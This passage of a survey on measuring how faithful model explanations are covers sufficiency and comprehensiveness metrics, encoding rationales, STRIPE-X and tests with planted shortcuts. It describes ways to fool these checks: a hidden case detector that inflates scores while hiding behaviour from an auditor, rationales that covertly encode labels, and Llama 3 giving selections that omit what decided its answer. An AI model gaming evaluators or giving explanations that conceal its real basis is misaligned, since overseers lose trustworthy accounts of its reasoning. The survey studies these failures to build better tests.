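In practice, EVAL-X is weak on very short rationales because it has to extrapolate to them. If training hides each word of a 100-word review half the time, the training data will almost never include a review cut down to one word. Encoded rationales can also score well on EVAL-X, as *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports.

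### Rationales that predict better than the full input

Some rationales seem to contain more information about the label than the text they came from. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that this can happen only if the method that produced the rationale had access to the label. A short derivation shows why. Let p(y | x) be the true probability of label y given the input, and let S be the features that a method selects using x alone. Then

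E[log p(y | x)] − E[log p(y | x_S)] = E[KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S))] ≥ 0

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so on average the selected features can't predict the label better than the full input does. The proof fails if the selection S also depends on the label y, because each label can then get the selection that makes it look most likely.

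Jethani and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital discharge summary that implies a 55% chance of readmission. The summary includes the words "denies chest pain," and leaving out "denies" might raise the apparent chance to 80%. Suppose, as an invented addition to their example, that a different selection from the summary would lower it to 25%. A method with access to the outcome can use the first selection for patients who return and the second for those who don't, so it assigns the true outcomes probabilities of 0.80 and 0.75. Its average log-probability is −0.25, compared with −0.69 for the full summary. A method without access to the outcome has to make the same selection for every patient with this summary, and would score −0.85 with the first selection or −0.89 with the second.

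The human explanations in e-SNLI may be an example of this, since their writers knew the correct label. Wiegreffe and colleagues' classifier recovered the label from the explanations more often than Kumar and Talukdar's direct classifier did from the sentence pairs, but the comparison is loose because the two classifiers are different models.

Replacing the correct label with the model's prediction removes the advantage on average, because the prediction depends only on the input. But on a single input, the rationale can still make the predicted label look more certain than it is. A clinician who read only the selected words would put the risk at 80%, when the full summary supports 55%.

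The result is of limited use in tests of faithfulness, where the target is the model's own label. The input fully determines that label, so nothing can predict it better than the input does. The "the" and comma code predicts the label just as well as the input, so the result cannot be used to detect it.

### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem precisely for extractive rationales. Such a rationale conveys which features the selector chose, v, and what values they have, a. Let E_v equal 1 if the selector chose exactly the set v, and 0 otherwise. A rationale is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability, the label y still depends on E_v once the values are known:

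y is not independent of E_v, given x_v = a

In the film reviews, the label's probability is 0.5 given that "the" is present and 1 given that the selector chose it, so the rationale is encoding. Puli and colleagues give the example of a selector that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair color when it isn't. If a rationale is not encoding, all the information it provides about the label comes from the values it displays.

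The definition also covers a subtler omission, that of control-flow features, which determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues had identified this problem in their 2021 paper. In patients with chest pain, for example, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death if the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can return whichever image matters and leave out the troponin level that determined the choice.

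Puli and colleagues give a small example in which this can be measured. Let a, b and c be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. A selector returns a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Someone who knows this rule can predict the label from the selector's output with 90% accuracy. The value of a alone predicts the label with only 70% accuracy, because a is irrelevant in half the cases. The other 20 points come from the choice of feature, which reveals c.

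This selection would also pass the tests meant to prevent degeneration. It is short, it predicts the label as well as the full input does, and the leftover features carry no information about the label, so it meets all the conditions in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* while concealing c. Puli and colleagues prove that Hooker and colleagues' retraining method also gives it the best possible score, since that method checks how well the leftover features predict the label.

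They distinguish two standards for a score. A weak detector never gives its highest score to an encoding rationale. A strong detector also ranks every non-encoding rationale above every encoding one. EVAL-X is a weak detector only. Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · I(E_v; y | x_v = a), averaged over rationales

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much the selection reveals about the label beyond the values, and α is the weight of the penalty. They prove that STRIPE-X is a strong detector if α is large enough, and they use α = 20. The coin-flip probabilities give these scores (higher is better):

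| Selection | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, plus a or b as c directs | no | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| a or b as c directs, without c | yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| always a | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| always c | no | −0.69 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X gives its best score to the complete rationale, as the theorem requires. But if a rationale may contain only one feature, the encoding selection scores highest. Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to avoid encoding, but it still chose encoding selections in Puli and colleagues' experiments. In pictures where a color patch determined whether the upper or the lower animal photo set the label, REAL-X could select only one patch, and it always selected the relevant photo without the color.

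In 2024, Puli and colleagues found similar behavior in the language model Llama 3. They gave it short texts about a day and a film, such as one in which the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow." Each text ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. Llama 3 had to judge the film and select all the words its judgment depended on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the ending that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below −0.69, the lowest score a non-encoding rationale can get on this task.

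Avoiding encoding is not enough to make a rationale faithful. A method that always returned the first word of each text would be non-encoding, because the position it selects never varies. STRIPE-X would rank it above Llama 3's selections, even though "hollow" is at least part of why the review is negative. The strong standard ranks any encoding rationale below an uninformative one, so it works better as a test for hidden information than as an overall measure of quality.

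Puli and colleagues also distinguish explaining data from explaining a model. Explaining a model requires labels drawn from the model's own outputs. Even with those labels, neither their scores nor LAS, REV or RORA can distinguish two models that behave alike but compute differently. The definition doesn't yet extend to free-text rationales, since a newly written sentence is not a set of input features with values. The templates in e-SNLI work much like a code, but this mathematics doesn't apply to them directly.

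### Metrics that rank explanations in opposite orders

Even without encoding, a rationale can be sufficient but fail on comprehensiveness, as "wonderful" did when "superb" was in the same review. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that, for networks that classify graphs, a rationale's necessity (the paper's counterpart of comprehensiveness) is above zero only if the rationale overlaps with every minimal set of features that guarantees the label.

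Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, ask what such disagreements mean. They compare sufficiency and comprehensiveness with infidelity, which applies to explanations that give each feature a numerical importance score:

infidelity = E[(predicted change − actual change)²]

The expectation is over a chosen set of changes to the input, and lower values are better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three metrics can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Edin and colleagues had already shown this for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

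An invented review shows all three reversals. A model gives "A wonderful, superb film, not dull" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Deleting "wonderful" lowers this to 0.90, and deleting "not" lowers it to 0.60. The probability is 0.90 for "wonderful" alone and 0.50 for "not" alone. Each explanation below scores both words, and the higher-scoring word is its rationale. Infidelity is averaged over the two single-word deletions.

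| Explanation | Score for "wonderful" | Score for "not" | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 10.81 |

B scores better than A on sufficiency but worse on the other two metrics. C scores better than B on comprehensiveness because C puts "not" first, but worse on infidelity because C's numbers are far too large.

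Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because researchers fill in a shared but incomplete requirement in different ways, rather than because they hold rival ideas of faithfulness or measure the same quantity with different errors. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but a highlighted word doesn't come with a definite claim. It could mean that the word is enough for the label or that the label depended on it. Sufficiency tests the first claim and comprehensiveness the second. An evaluator also has to choose which altered inputs to compare and how to combine the results. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath prove in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe* that an explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another, so the choice of inputs can decide the outcome.

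On this view, anyone who uses a metric has to justify it by the explanation's claims and purpose. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices in which US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method proposed by Wells Fargo researchers splits the joint effect equally, giving the short history and the heavy use 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

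The split is defensible if the notice should divide responsibility for the refusal, but it may hide what applicants most need to know if the notice should help them find errors or improve their chances. The law requires accurate reasons but doesn't settle which purpose the notice should serve.

Shanklin and colleagues quote a harsher earlier conclusion, that some of the metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios." Puli and colleagues' proofs support a version of this. If a score is meant to show that the displayed features predict the label, it is defective when it ranks a selection that merely encodes the label highest, whatever the score is used for.

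The two views conflict less than they seem to. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test different claims, so a conflict between them doesn't show that either is broken. But a metric can also fail to test the claim it is used to support. Shanklin and colleagues' framework covers only tests that measure how a fixed model responds to altered inputs, which excludes the new-classifier test. That test can support the claim that certain rationales go with certain labels, which is true even when the rationales are just "the" and a comma. It is not a valid test, in any setting, of whether the model decided because of the rationale's content, unless separate evidence shows that the classifier and the model use the same content.

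## Stress tests of the metrics: inflated scores and explanations known to be bad

Researchers can test a faithfulness metric much as they would test a weighing scale. They can change something that should not matter, such as the room the scale stands in. If the reading changes, the scale responds to something besides weight. They can also weigh two objects of known weight and check that the heavier one gives the higher reading.

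To test whether a metric's scores can be inflated, researchers keep a model's predictions and explanations fixed and change something else about the model. A second test needs a pair of explanations, one known to be more faithful than the other. Such pairs are hard to find because nobody can certify that an explanation of an ordinary neural network is faithful. Researchers therefore either make one explanation so bad that nobody would defend it or build a model whose reasons they know in advance.

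### Better scores for the same explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues tested whether ERASER's two scores can be inflated. These scores rely on reduced inputs, which look so unlike normal text that a classifier can learn to recognize them.

Hsia and colleagues train such a classifier, which they call a case detector, and place it in front of the original model. For film reviews it has five classes: an ordinary review, a rationale for "positive," a rationale for "negative," a review with its rationale for "positive" removed, and a review with its rationale for "negative" removed. Ordinary reviews go to the original model. If the detector classifies the input as a rationale for "positive," the altered model outputs a probability of 1 for that label. If it classifies the input as a review with its rationale for "positive" removed,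 the altered model outputs a probability of 0.

In one example, a model gives "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive, and 0.4 once the rationale is deleted, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. An altered model still outputs 0.7 for the full review but 0 for the reduced one, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7. In general, if a model gives its label a probability of c on the full text, the best possible comprehensiveness is c and the best possible sufficiency is c − 1.

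The table gives their results on movie reviews, with rationales made of the top 10% of tokens. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up how sensitive the model's output is to each token as the input changes from blank to the full text. (Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, but here lower is better, as in ERASER.)

| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, altered | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, altered |
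|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Comprehensiveness rose by 0.59 on average, while sufficiency improved by only 0.05. Sufficiency had less room to improve because the original model already gave its label an average probability of 85.8% from the rationale alone. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, sufficiency improved by 0.20 on average.

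The random explanations are the most worrying case because they have no connection to the model, yet they scored better on both measures with the altered model than any real method did with the original. The published scores for random explanations are identical for the movie reviews and BoolQ, so one set may be a copying error. But the comprehensiveness scores on MultiRC follow the same pattern. Random explanations scored 0.10 with the original model and 0.75 with the altered one, while the best real method scored 0.31 with the original.

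The model's accuracy on ordinary movie reviews did not change. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell by up to 1.5 points on two of the five datasets, presumably because the detector sometimes mistook ordinary texts for reduced ones.

People use the scores to learn how a model handles full texts. On those, the altered model passes the text to the original one, so an explanation of the label should be about as faithful for either model. The explanation's comprehensiveness can nevertheless differ by 0.71 between the two, because the altered model's output collapses when the rationale is missing. The scores describe that collapse correctly, but it doesn't show how the model handles full texts.

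### Does inflation need a manipulator?

An ordinary model has no case detector unless someone adds one, which is reassuring for a researcher who trains a model for accuracy alone and then compares explanation methods on it. In the original movie-review model, comprehensiveness did separate LIME's explanations, which scored 0.38, from random ones, which scored 0.01. Sufficiency did less well even without tampering. Random explanations scored 0.06, better than attention or integrated gradients, if that row of the published table is correct.

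The reply is much less reassuring when the party being assessed controls the model. If a regulator required lenders to report comprehensiveness scores for their credit models, a lender could add a detector, and an auditor who saw only the scores and the ordinary decisions could not tell.

Scores can also become inflated without any intent to deceive. Hsia and colleagues reject the idea that optimizing a metric within its rules is "mere gaming," because benchmarks exist to encourage such optimization. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, took real advances in computer vision, but their detector shows that ERASER scores can improve without any advance in explanation. The random search by Hase, Xie and Bansal showed that even without optimization, a model may respond to fragments in arbitrary ways.

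Training a model to do well on a metric could also inflate its scores. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that inserts text into a prompt and rewards the model if its explanation mentions the insertion when, and only when, the insertion changed the answer. The reward is a proxy for an existing faithfulness metric, though not for sufficiency. Even with nobody trying to cheat, a model could in principle earn the reward by learning to treat inserted text as a special case, while explaining its other decisions no better than before. Evidence that such training works must therefore come from a test the model was not trained on.

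### Rationales that pass a test for encoding

Hsia and colleagues also attacked EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on text with randomly hidden words to expose rationales that merely encode the label. They built two methods that encode the label in rationales for movie reviews. One uses the training data to calculate how much more often each word occurs with one label than with the other. Once the model has labeled a review, the method returns the words in it that are most typical of that label. It uses nothing from the model except the label, and anyone with the same word list can recover the label every time.

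| Words in the rationale | EVAL-X accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 |
| 5 | 77.6 |
| 10 | 83.7 |
| 20 | 89.4 |
| 100 | 92.4 |

The model itself was right on 92.5% of reviews. Hsia and colleagues count a code as detected if accuracy under EVAL-X is more than 10% lower than that, so the ten-word rationales escape detection. The margin is narrow, given that the result varied by about 5 points between training runs of EVAL-X, and Hsia and colleagues chose the threshold themselves. Rationales of twenty words or more escape detection by a wider margin.

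The other code searches the review for a single word that makes EVAL-X output the desired label. With a copy of EVAL-X, this method can match the model's accuracy exactly. Hsia and colleagues also tried it without a copy, by training four approximations of EVAL-X and combining their votes. Accuracy then ranged from 80.0 to 91.0%, depending on the length of the rationale.

This is consistent with the proof by Puli and colleagues that EVAL-X never gives its highest score to an encoding rationale, because the proof allows such a rationale to score nearly as high. The words in the first code are also real evidence, unlike "the" and a comma, since a review that contains "superb" is probably positive. But the code hides that it picks one side. If a review contains both "superb" and "dull", the code selects whichever word fits the label. EVAL-X can test whether the chosen words point to the label,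 but not whether the model relied on them.

### Real explanations against random ones

Tests with a known answer ask whether a metric gives better scores to better explanations. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, call this ability diagnosticity. For a metric F and two explanations u and v of the same prediction,

D(F) = P(F scores u as more faithful than v, given that u is more faithful than v)

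They use random importance scores as the unfaithful explanation v. The explanation u comes from one of six versions of established methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and word omission, which deletes one word at a time and records the change in probability. They compare 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models, BERT and a convolutional network (CNN), an older design. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each metric ranked the real explanation above the random one, and the number of model runs the metric needs per explanation.

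| Metric | What it measures | BERT | CNN | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | fall in probability without the top tokens | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | fall in probability with only the top tokens | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | whether probability rises in step with importance as tokens are added | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Decision flip, fraction | share of tokens to delete before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
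| Correlation | whether importance and probability fall together as tokens are deleted | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Decision flip, top token | whether deleting the top token changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

Comprehensiveness ranked first and sufficiency second for both models, though sufficiency beat monotonicity by only 0.3 points. Monotonicity did badly because deleting one token rarely changes the label, so most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure.

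Chan, Kong and Liang recommend using sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and researchers still follow that advice for newer models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how removing parts of a language model affects explanations, uses these two scores because of Chan, Kong and Liang's comparison.

The result supports using sufficiency to compare methods more than to certify a single rationale. Suppose the real explanation scores better than a random one 73.6% of the time, independently for each input. Over 100 inputs, a real method would then almost always win more comparisons than a random one. For a single input, however, the real explanation would fail to score better about one time in four.

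Even that success rate may not carry over to other settings. Zhao and Aletras made a similar comparison and found rates below 40% for both scores. Both studies counted ties as failures, so ties alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

The comparison also favors deletion scores because LIME and word omission themselves work by removing words. Distinguishing explanations from random numbers is an easy test, and a metric that passes it may still fail to distinguish a faithful rationale from a plausible one that the model never used.

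Chan, Kong and Liang concede that u is not guaranteed to be more faithful than v. They prove that if the chance of a wrongly ordered pair is below ε, the measured diagnosticity is off by less than ε. But ε is unknown, and if it were 10%, the measured diagnosticity could be off by almost 10 points, far more than the gap between the three best metrics.

### Explanations written with part of the input hidden

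A bad free-text explanation must still be an explanation, so a string of random words can't serve as one. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) made fluent but deficient explanations by hiding information from the model that wrote them. Their task was a version of e-SNLI in which a photo replaces the written premise. The explanation generator normally receives the photo, the hypothesis and the label, but for the deficient versions it received only one of these.

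They compared three metrics. The first was LAS, the leakage-adjusted score by Hase, Zhang and colleagues. The second was label-rationale association (LRA), by Wiegreffe and colleagues, which checks whether the label and the rationale are similarly robust to input noise. The third was their own metric, faithfulness-through-counterfactuals (FTC), which uses the explanation to rewrite the hypothesis and then checks whether the original model responds as the explanation implies.

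Suppose the hypothesis is "The dog is barking at the girl," the label is entailment, and the explanation is "The dog is an animal." The rewritten hypothesis is "The animal is barking at the girl," and a model that reasons as the explanation describes should still answer "entailment." If the explanation for a contradiction is that people are playing woodwind instruments and not the piano, replacing "the piano" with "woodwind instruments" should change the answer to entailment. FTC equals 1 minus the distance between the expected and actual answers.

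| What the generator received | LAS | LRA | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo, hypothesis and label | 0.047 | 0.788 | 0.126 |
| Hypothesis only | −0.035 | 0.561 | −0.200 |
| Photo only | −0.063 | 0.298 | −0.055 |
| Label only | 0.068 | 0.630 | −0.245 |

Explanations written with all the information scored best on LRA and FTC. On LAS, the best score went to explanations written from the label alone, which can't describe anything in the photo or the hypothesis. The difference is only 0.021, and the margins of error for LAS in its original study were wider than that, so it is safer to conclude that LAS failed to penalize these explanations than that it reliably scores them higher.

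This failure is awkward because the score was designed to correct for leakage. Sia and colleagues suggest that heavy leakage may overwhelm the correction. They also doubt that LRA's success means much, because LRA can give a high score whenever a different label leads to a different explanation, even if neither is faithful.

FTC improves on explanation-only tests by querying the model under study, but it depends on another language model to rewrite the hypothesis correctly. Another limitation of the test is that explanations written with all the information, though better informed, are not guaranteed to be faithful, as Sia and colleagues acknowledge.

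### Models with planted answers

In a stronger test, researchers control the reasons for a model's predictions. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added invented tokens to real training texts so that the tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, "#0" indicates one label and "#1" the other. In a harder version, these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present. In another, both tokens appear and their order determines the label.

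They then checked that the models had learned the rule. BERT and an older recurrent network (an LSTM) correctly labeled at least 99.7% of new texts with planted tokens. The same kinds of model trained without the planted examples got 50% of these texts right, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

A faithful explanation should now rank the planted tokens first. One simple method measures the size of the gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's representation. In seven of nine settings with BERT, at least 99% of the method's top-ranked tokens were planted. In most settings with the LSTM, only about half were. Another method multiplies the gradient by the token's representation. With the LSTM, it found the single planted token every time, but on long film reviews its precision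 fell to 35% when the rule needed a third token.

The results also depended on how the gradient was turned into a score. For BERT on short reviews with one planted token, precision fell from 99% to about 41% when the score was the average of the gradient's components instead of its overall size. Chan, Kong and Liang treated that average as one of six relatively faithful methods. It still does much better than chance, but the drop suggests that their "faithful" group may be uneven.

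Bastings and colleagues tested explanation methods, not sufficiency itself. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing sufficiency because it also reports sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. It covers five language models with up to 7 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5. In one example, a model has learned that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, but it reads a passage that places them in Ankara. The answer "Ankara" means the model used the passage, while "Newport" means it used its memory.

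Sun and colleagues then measured how well the five highest importance scores in the passage predict which source the model used. This is a kind of explanation-only test, but the scores are used to predict a fact about the model's process instead of the label. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, scores from deleting tokens one at a time typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty about the source, while scores from integrated gradients and attention removed only about 9%.

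Sun and colleagues call this surprising because both methods did well on the faithfulness metrics. But when they gave the models two passages and asked which one the answer came from, they saw a possible link between faithfulness scores and success at this task. The evidence against the metrics is therefore mixed, but a good score did not guarantee that an explanation could show something as basic as where the model got its answer.

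Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, apply the idea to free-text explanations. They edit one copy of a language model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

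Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on four tasks with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. No metric beat the 0.50 expected by chance on every task with both models. Simulatability, the closest of the seven to an explanation-only test, scored between 0.005 and 0.077. They link such low scores to yes-or-no outcomes, which produce many ties. When they made other metrics continuous, one rose from 0.008 to 0.824 on fact-checking with Qwen2.5.

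However, finer scoring may not be enough for simulatability. Both explanations say that Rihanna isn't a singer, so an observer can predict "No" from either. A continuous score would show which explanation supports "No" more strongly, but not which belief the model holds, unless the observer shares that belief. An explanation-only classifier has the same problem whenever two different reasons lead to the same label.

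These results depend on whether the edits worked. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made the edits through the prompt and wrote the explanations to match the edits instead of taking them from the model. They checked the edits by testing whether each model assigned a higher probability to the explanation written for it than to the other one. This was nearly always true for fact-checking but less than half the time for analogies, so some of the analogy explanations treated as faithful may not be. Models of up to 72 billion parameters showed no consistent improvement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites this study when it calls faithfulness "an open validation problem."

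### From planted answers to ordinary models

A metric or explanation method that fails on a planted answer probably shouldn't be trusted on harder cases, because planted answers are unusually simple. Success on a planted answer is weaker evidence about how it will perform on those cases. In experiments by Bastings and colleagues, perfect results on a one-token rule did not carry over to a two-token rule, even for the same type of model. A naturally trained model may combine dozens of weak clues, which no planted token represents.

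The checks also cover only the planted examples. Near-perfect accuracy shows that "#0" determines the label when it is present, but not how the model labels ordinary reviews.

Planted tests also often leave out redundant evidence. Sun and colleagues use only passages that contradict the model's memory, because an answer supported by both would not show which one the model used. They acknowledge that which source the model used is unknown in such cases. But redundancy makes sufficiency hard to interpret, as when a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", so these tests can't show how the score behaves where it is most likely to mislead.

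*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) objects that inserting random words takes models away from natural data. It instead tests whether the explanations of 18 leading language models help predict their behavior, without inserting anything. This avoids the artificial setup, but leaves no known answer to check the explanations against.

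## Testing explanations written by large language models

Sufficiency tests work poorly on a chatbot's explanations of its own answers. The explanation is new text, so the original-model test has no input tokens to keep. Researchers could instead show the model only its explanation and ask for the answer again. But these explanations often state the answer ("so the patient probably has heart disease"), in which case almost any reader can repeat it.

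*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a language model can also give different answers, and different explanations, to an identical prompt. If a model answers "yes" in 80% of runs and "no" in the rest, two runs on the same question will disagree 32% of the time. A researcher who deletes a few words, runs the model once and sees a new answer may therefore blame the deletion for a change it didn't cause. Comparing probabilities, as ERASER does, would avoid this, but some models are available only through services that don't return probabilities. Researchers then have to estimate them from repeated runs.

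According to the same position paper, removing a comma can change a model's answer, and asking for an explanation can lower its accuracy. Deleting text can make a model refuse to answer. If a language model writes the altered inputs, they may contain patterns that the tested model can exploit. Repeated runs reduce the effect of random variation but don't solve the other problems, so the paper recommends measuring sensitivity to wording separately.

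### Rebuilding an input from the explanation

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, got around the missing tokens by turning the explanation back into an input. They tested small models built on T5-Base. Let f(x) be the model's label for input x, and let R(x, e) be a new input built from x and the explanation e. The explanation fails the test if

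f(R(x, e)) ≠ f(x)

This reconstruction test is a version of the original-model test for free text.

The e-SNLI templates that cause so much trouble for explanation-only classifiers make this test possible. In "Just because X doesn't mean Y," X becomes the new premise and Y the new hypothesis. In one example, the premise describes people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going in to work. The model labeled this pair "neutral" and generated the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." It labeled the rebuilt pair, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat," as entailment, so the stated reason wasn't enough to produce "neutral." An explanation-only classifier would probably have missed this because the words "just because," which the rebuilt pair leaves out, reveal the label.

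Atanasova and colleagues could rebuild only 39 to 45% of the e-SNLI pairs, because X and Y both have to be full sentences. An explanation such as "A dog is an animal" is therefore untestable. Explanations failed for 7.7 to 9.7% of all test pairs, depending on the model, which is about 17 to 24% of the pairs they could rebuild. (These figures come from the results table. The text of the paper gives a maximum of 14%.)

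Failures were more common on ComVE, where the model has to pick which of two sentences violates common sense. The test replaces the sensible sentence with the model's explanation, and between 22.7% and 40.3% of explanations failed. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks," one model picked the sentence about monkeys and explained, "Monkeys have short necks." When this explanation replaced the sentence about giraffes, the model picked the explanation as the sentence that made no sense. Some failures may occur only because the rebuilt pairs are out-of-distribution. The two sentences in an original ComVE pair tend to have similar wording, whereas an explanation is often a negation with different wording.

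Passing the test is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a model labels the example of the man inspecting a uniform "contradiction" and explains, "A man cannot be inspecting a uniform and sleeping simultaneously." The rebuilt pair would be "A man is inspecting a uniform" and "The man is sleeping." A model that reacts only to the word "sleeping" would again answer "contradiction," so the explanation would pass even though it doesn't describe how the model chose its label.

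The test also needs a new set of rules for every dataset. Atanasova and colleagues could not write any for CoS-E, and suggest training a model to rebuild the inputs.

### Sufficiency for any explanation

Nguyen and colleagues have the explained model write the new inputs itself, after first defining what sufficiency means for an arbitrary explanation. An extractive rationale is sufficient, in their account, if the model's output stays the same on average over other inputs that contain the selected features. For any other explanation, the average runs over other inputs that could have the same explanation. In symbols, e is sufficient for x if

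p(y | x) = Σ q(x′ | e) · p(y | x′) for every output y

Here p(y | x) is the model's probability of output y, the sum runs over alternative inputs x′, and q(x′ | e) is the probability of each alternative given the explanation.

The result depends heavily on q, even when the model and the explanation stay the same. The explanation "A man who is inspecting a uniform is awake" fits both the hypothesis "The man is sleeping," which it contradicts, and "The man is awake," which it supports. Suppose the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.98 for the original pair, which is about sleeping, and 0.02 when the hypothesis says that the man is awake. If 95% of the alternatives are about sleeping, the average is 0.93, and the explanation is nearly sufficient. If half of them are, the average is 0.50, and the explanation is far from sufficient.

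Nguyen and colleagues prove that whether an explanation is sufficient can depend on the choice of inputs. This happens whenever the model's output varies across the inputs that fit the explanation. The explanation is sufficient if the distribution puts all its weight on inputs with the original output, and insufficient if it puts all its weight on inputs with a different output. The choice makes no difference only when the explanation determines the output for every input it fits.

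A claim that an explanation is sufficient is incomplete unless it specifies which inputs the claim covers. Older tests make that choice implicitly. ERASER in effect uses only one unusual input, the rationale with everything else deleted. An explanation-only classifier relies on the mix of inputs and labels in its training data.

Nguyen and colleagues choose inputs that are likely under the model itself. To compute their metric, SCSuff (self-consistent sufficiency), they have the model answer the original input and explain its answer. They then give it the explanation and instruct it to write alternative inputs that fit the explanation. The model answers each alternative, and the metric compares the distribution of these answers with the distribution for the original input.

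With this design, researchers don't have to guess the hidden influence beforehand. In a targeted test, a researcher might ask whether 3! equals 3 or 6, add a hint that the answer is 3, and check whether the explanation mentions the hint. This test finds only influences the researcher thought to plant. Nguyen and colleagues report that SCSuff agrees with targeted tests where both apply.

They found that the explanations were generally insufficient, even though the model had chosen the alternative inputs itself, which ought to favor it. Sufficiency scores were only weakly correlated with the model's size, its accuracy or the spread of its answers. (*Sufficiency is Relative*, an earlier version of the paper, reported no correlation.) But they could predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal representation of the last token, so developers may be able to detect insufficient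 explanations from the model's internal representations.

A finding that explanations are generally insufficient doesn't show that they are generally unfaithful. People rarely repeat in an explanation what their listener already knows from the question. An explanation that leaves out those facts, such as "A woman is a person," fits many inputs with different answers. A low score may also mean that the model is poor at writing inputs to fit an explanation.

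High scores need similar care. A model that reacts only to "sleeping" might write alternatives that all contain "sleeping," and it would then give them all the same label. If an explanation states the model's answer, the model could also score well by writing inputs to suit that answer and ignoring the reasons. An evaluator would have to remove the stated answer first, but wording typical of it might remain.

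### Checking each factor that a model names

If a model may name only factors from a fixed list, researchers can test each factor separately. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) did this in *Necessary or Sufficient?* with two synthetic tasks of 100 inputs each. In one, the model matches a client to one of 13 financial advisors, using 18 facts about the client such as age and investible assets. In the other, it rates the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combines an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, drawn from eight categories such as profanity and attempts to get around a model's safety rules (jailbreaks). After each answer, the model ranks the three factors it says influenced the answer most.

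Four of the eight models listed in the study are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort, so GPT-5.4 has half the weight in every average. The other four are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Each factor gets two scores, usually from three runs each, and higher is better for both:

necessity = share of runs in which changing the factor changes the answer

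sufficiency = share of runs in which keeping the factor and removing the others preserves the answer

These correspond to ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but they use answers instead of probabilities and apply to one factor at a time.

| Result, averaged over the eight models | Advisor choice | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
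| Correlation between the stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
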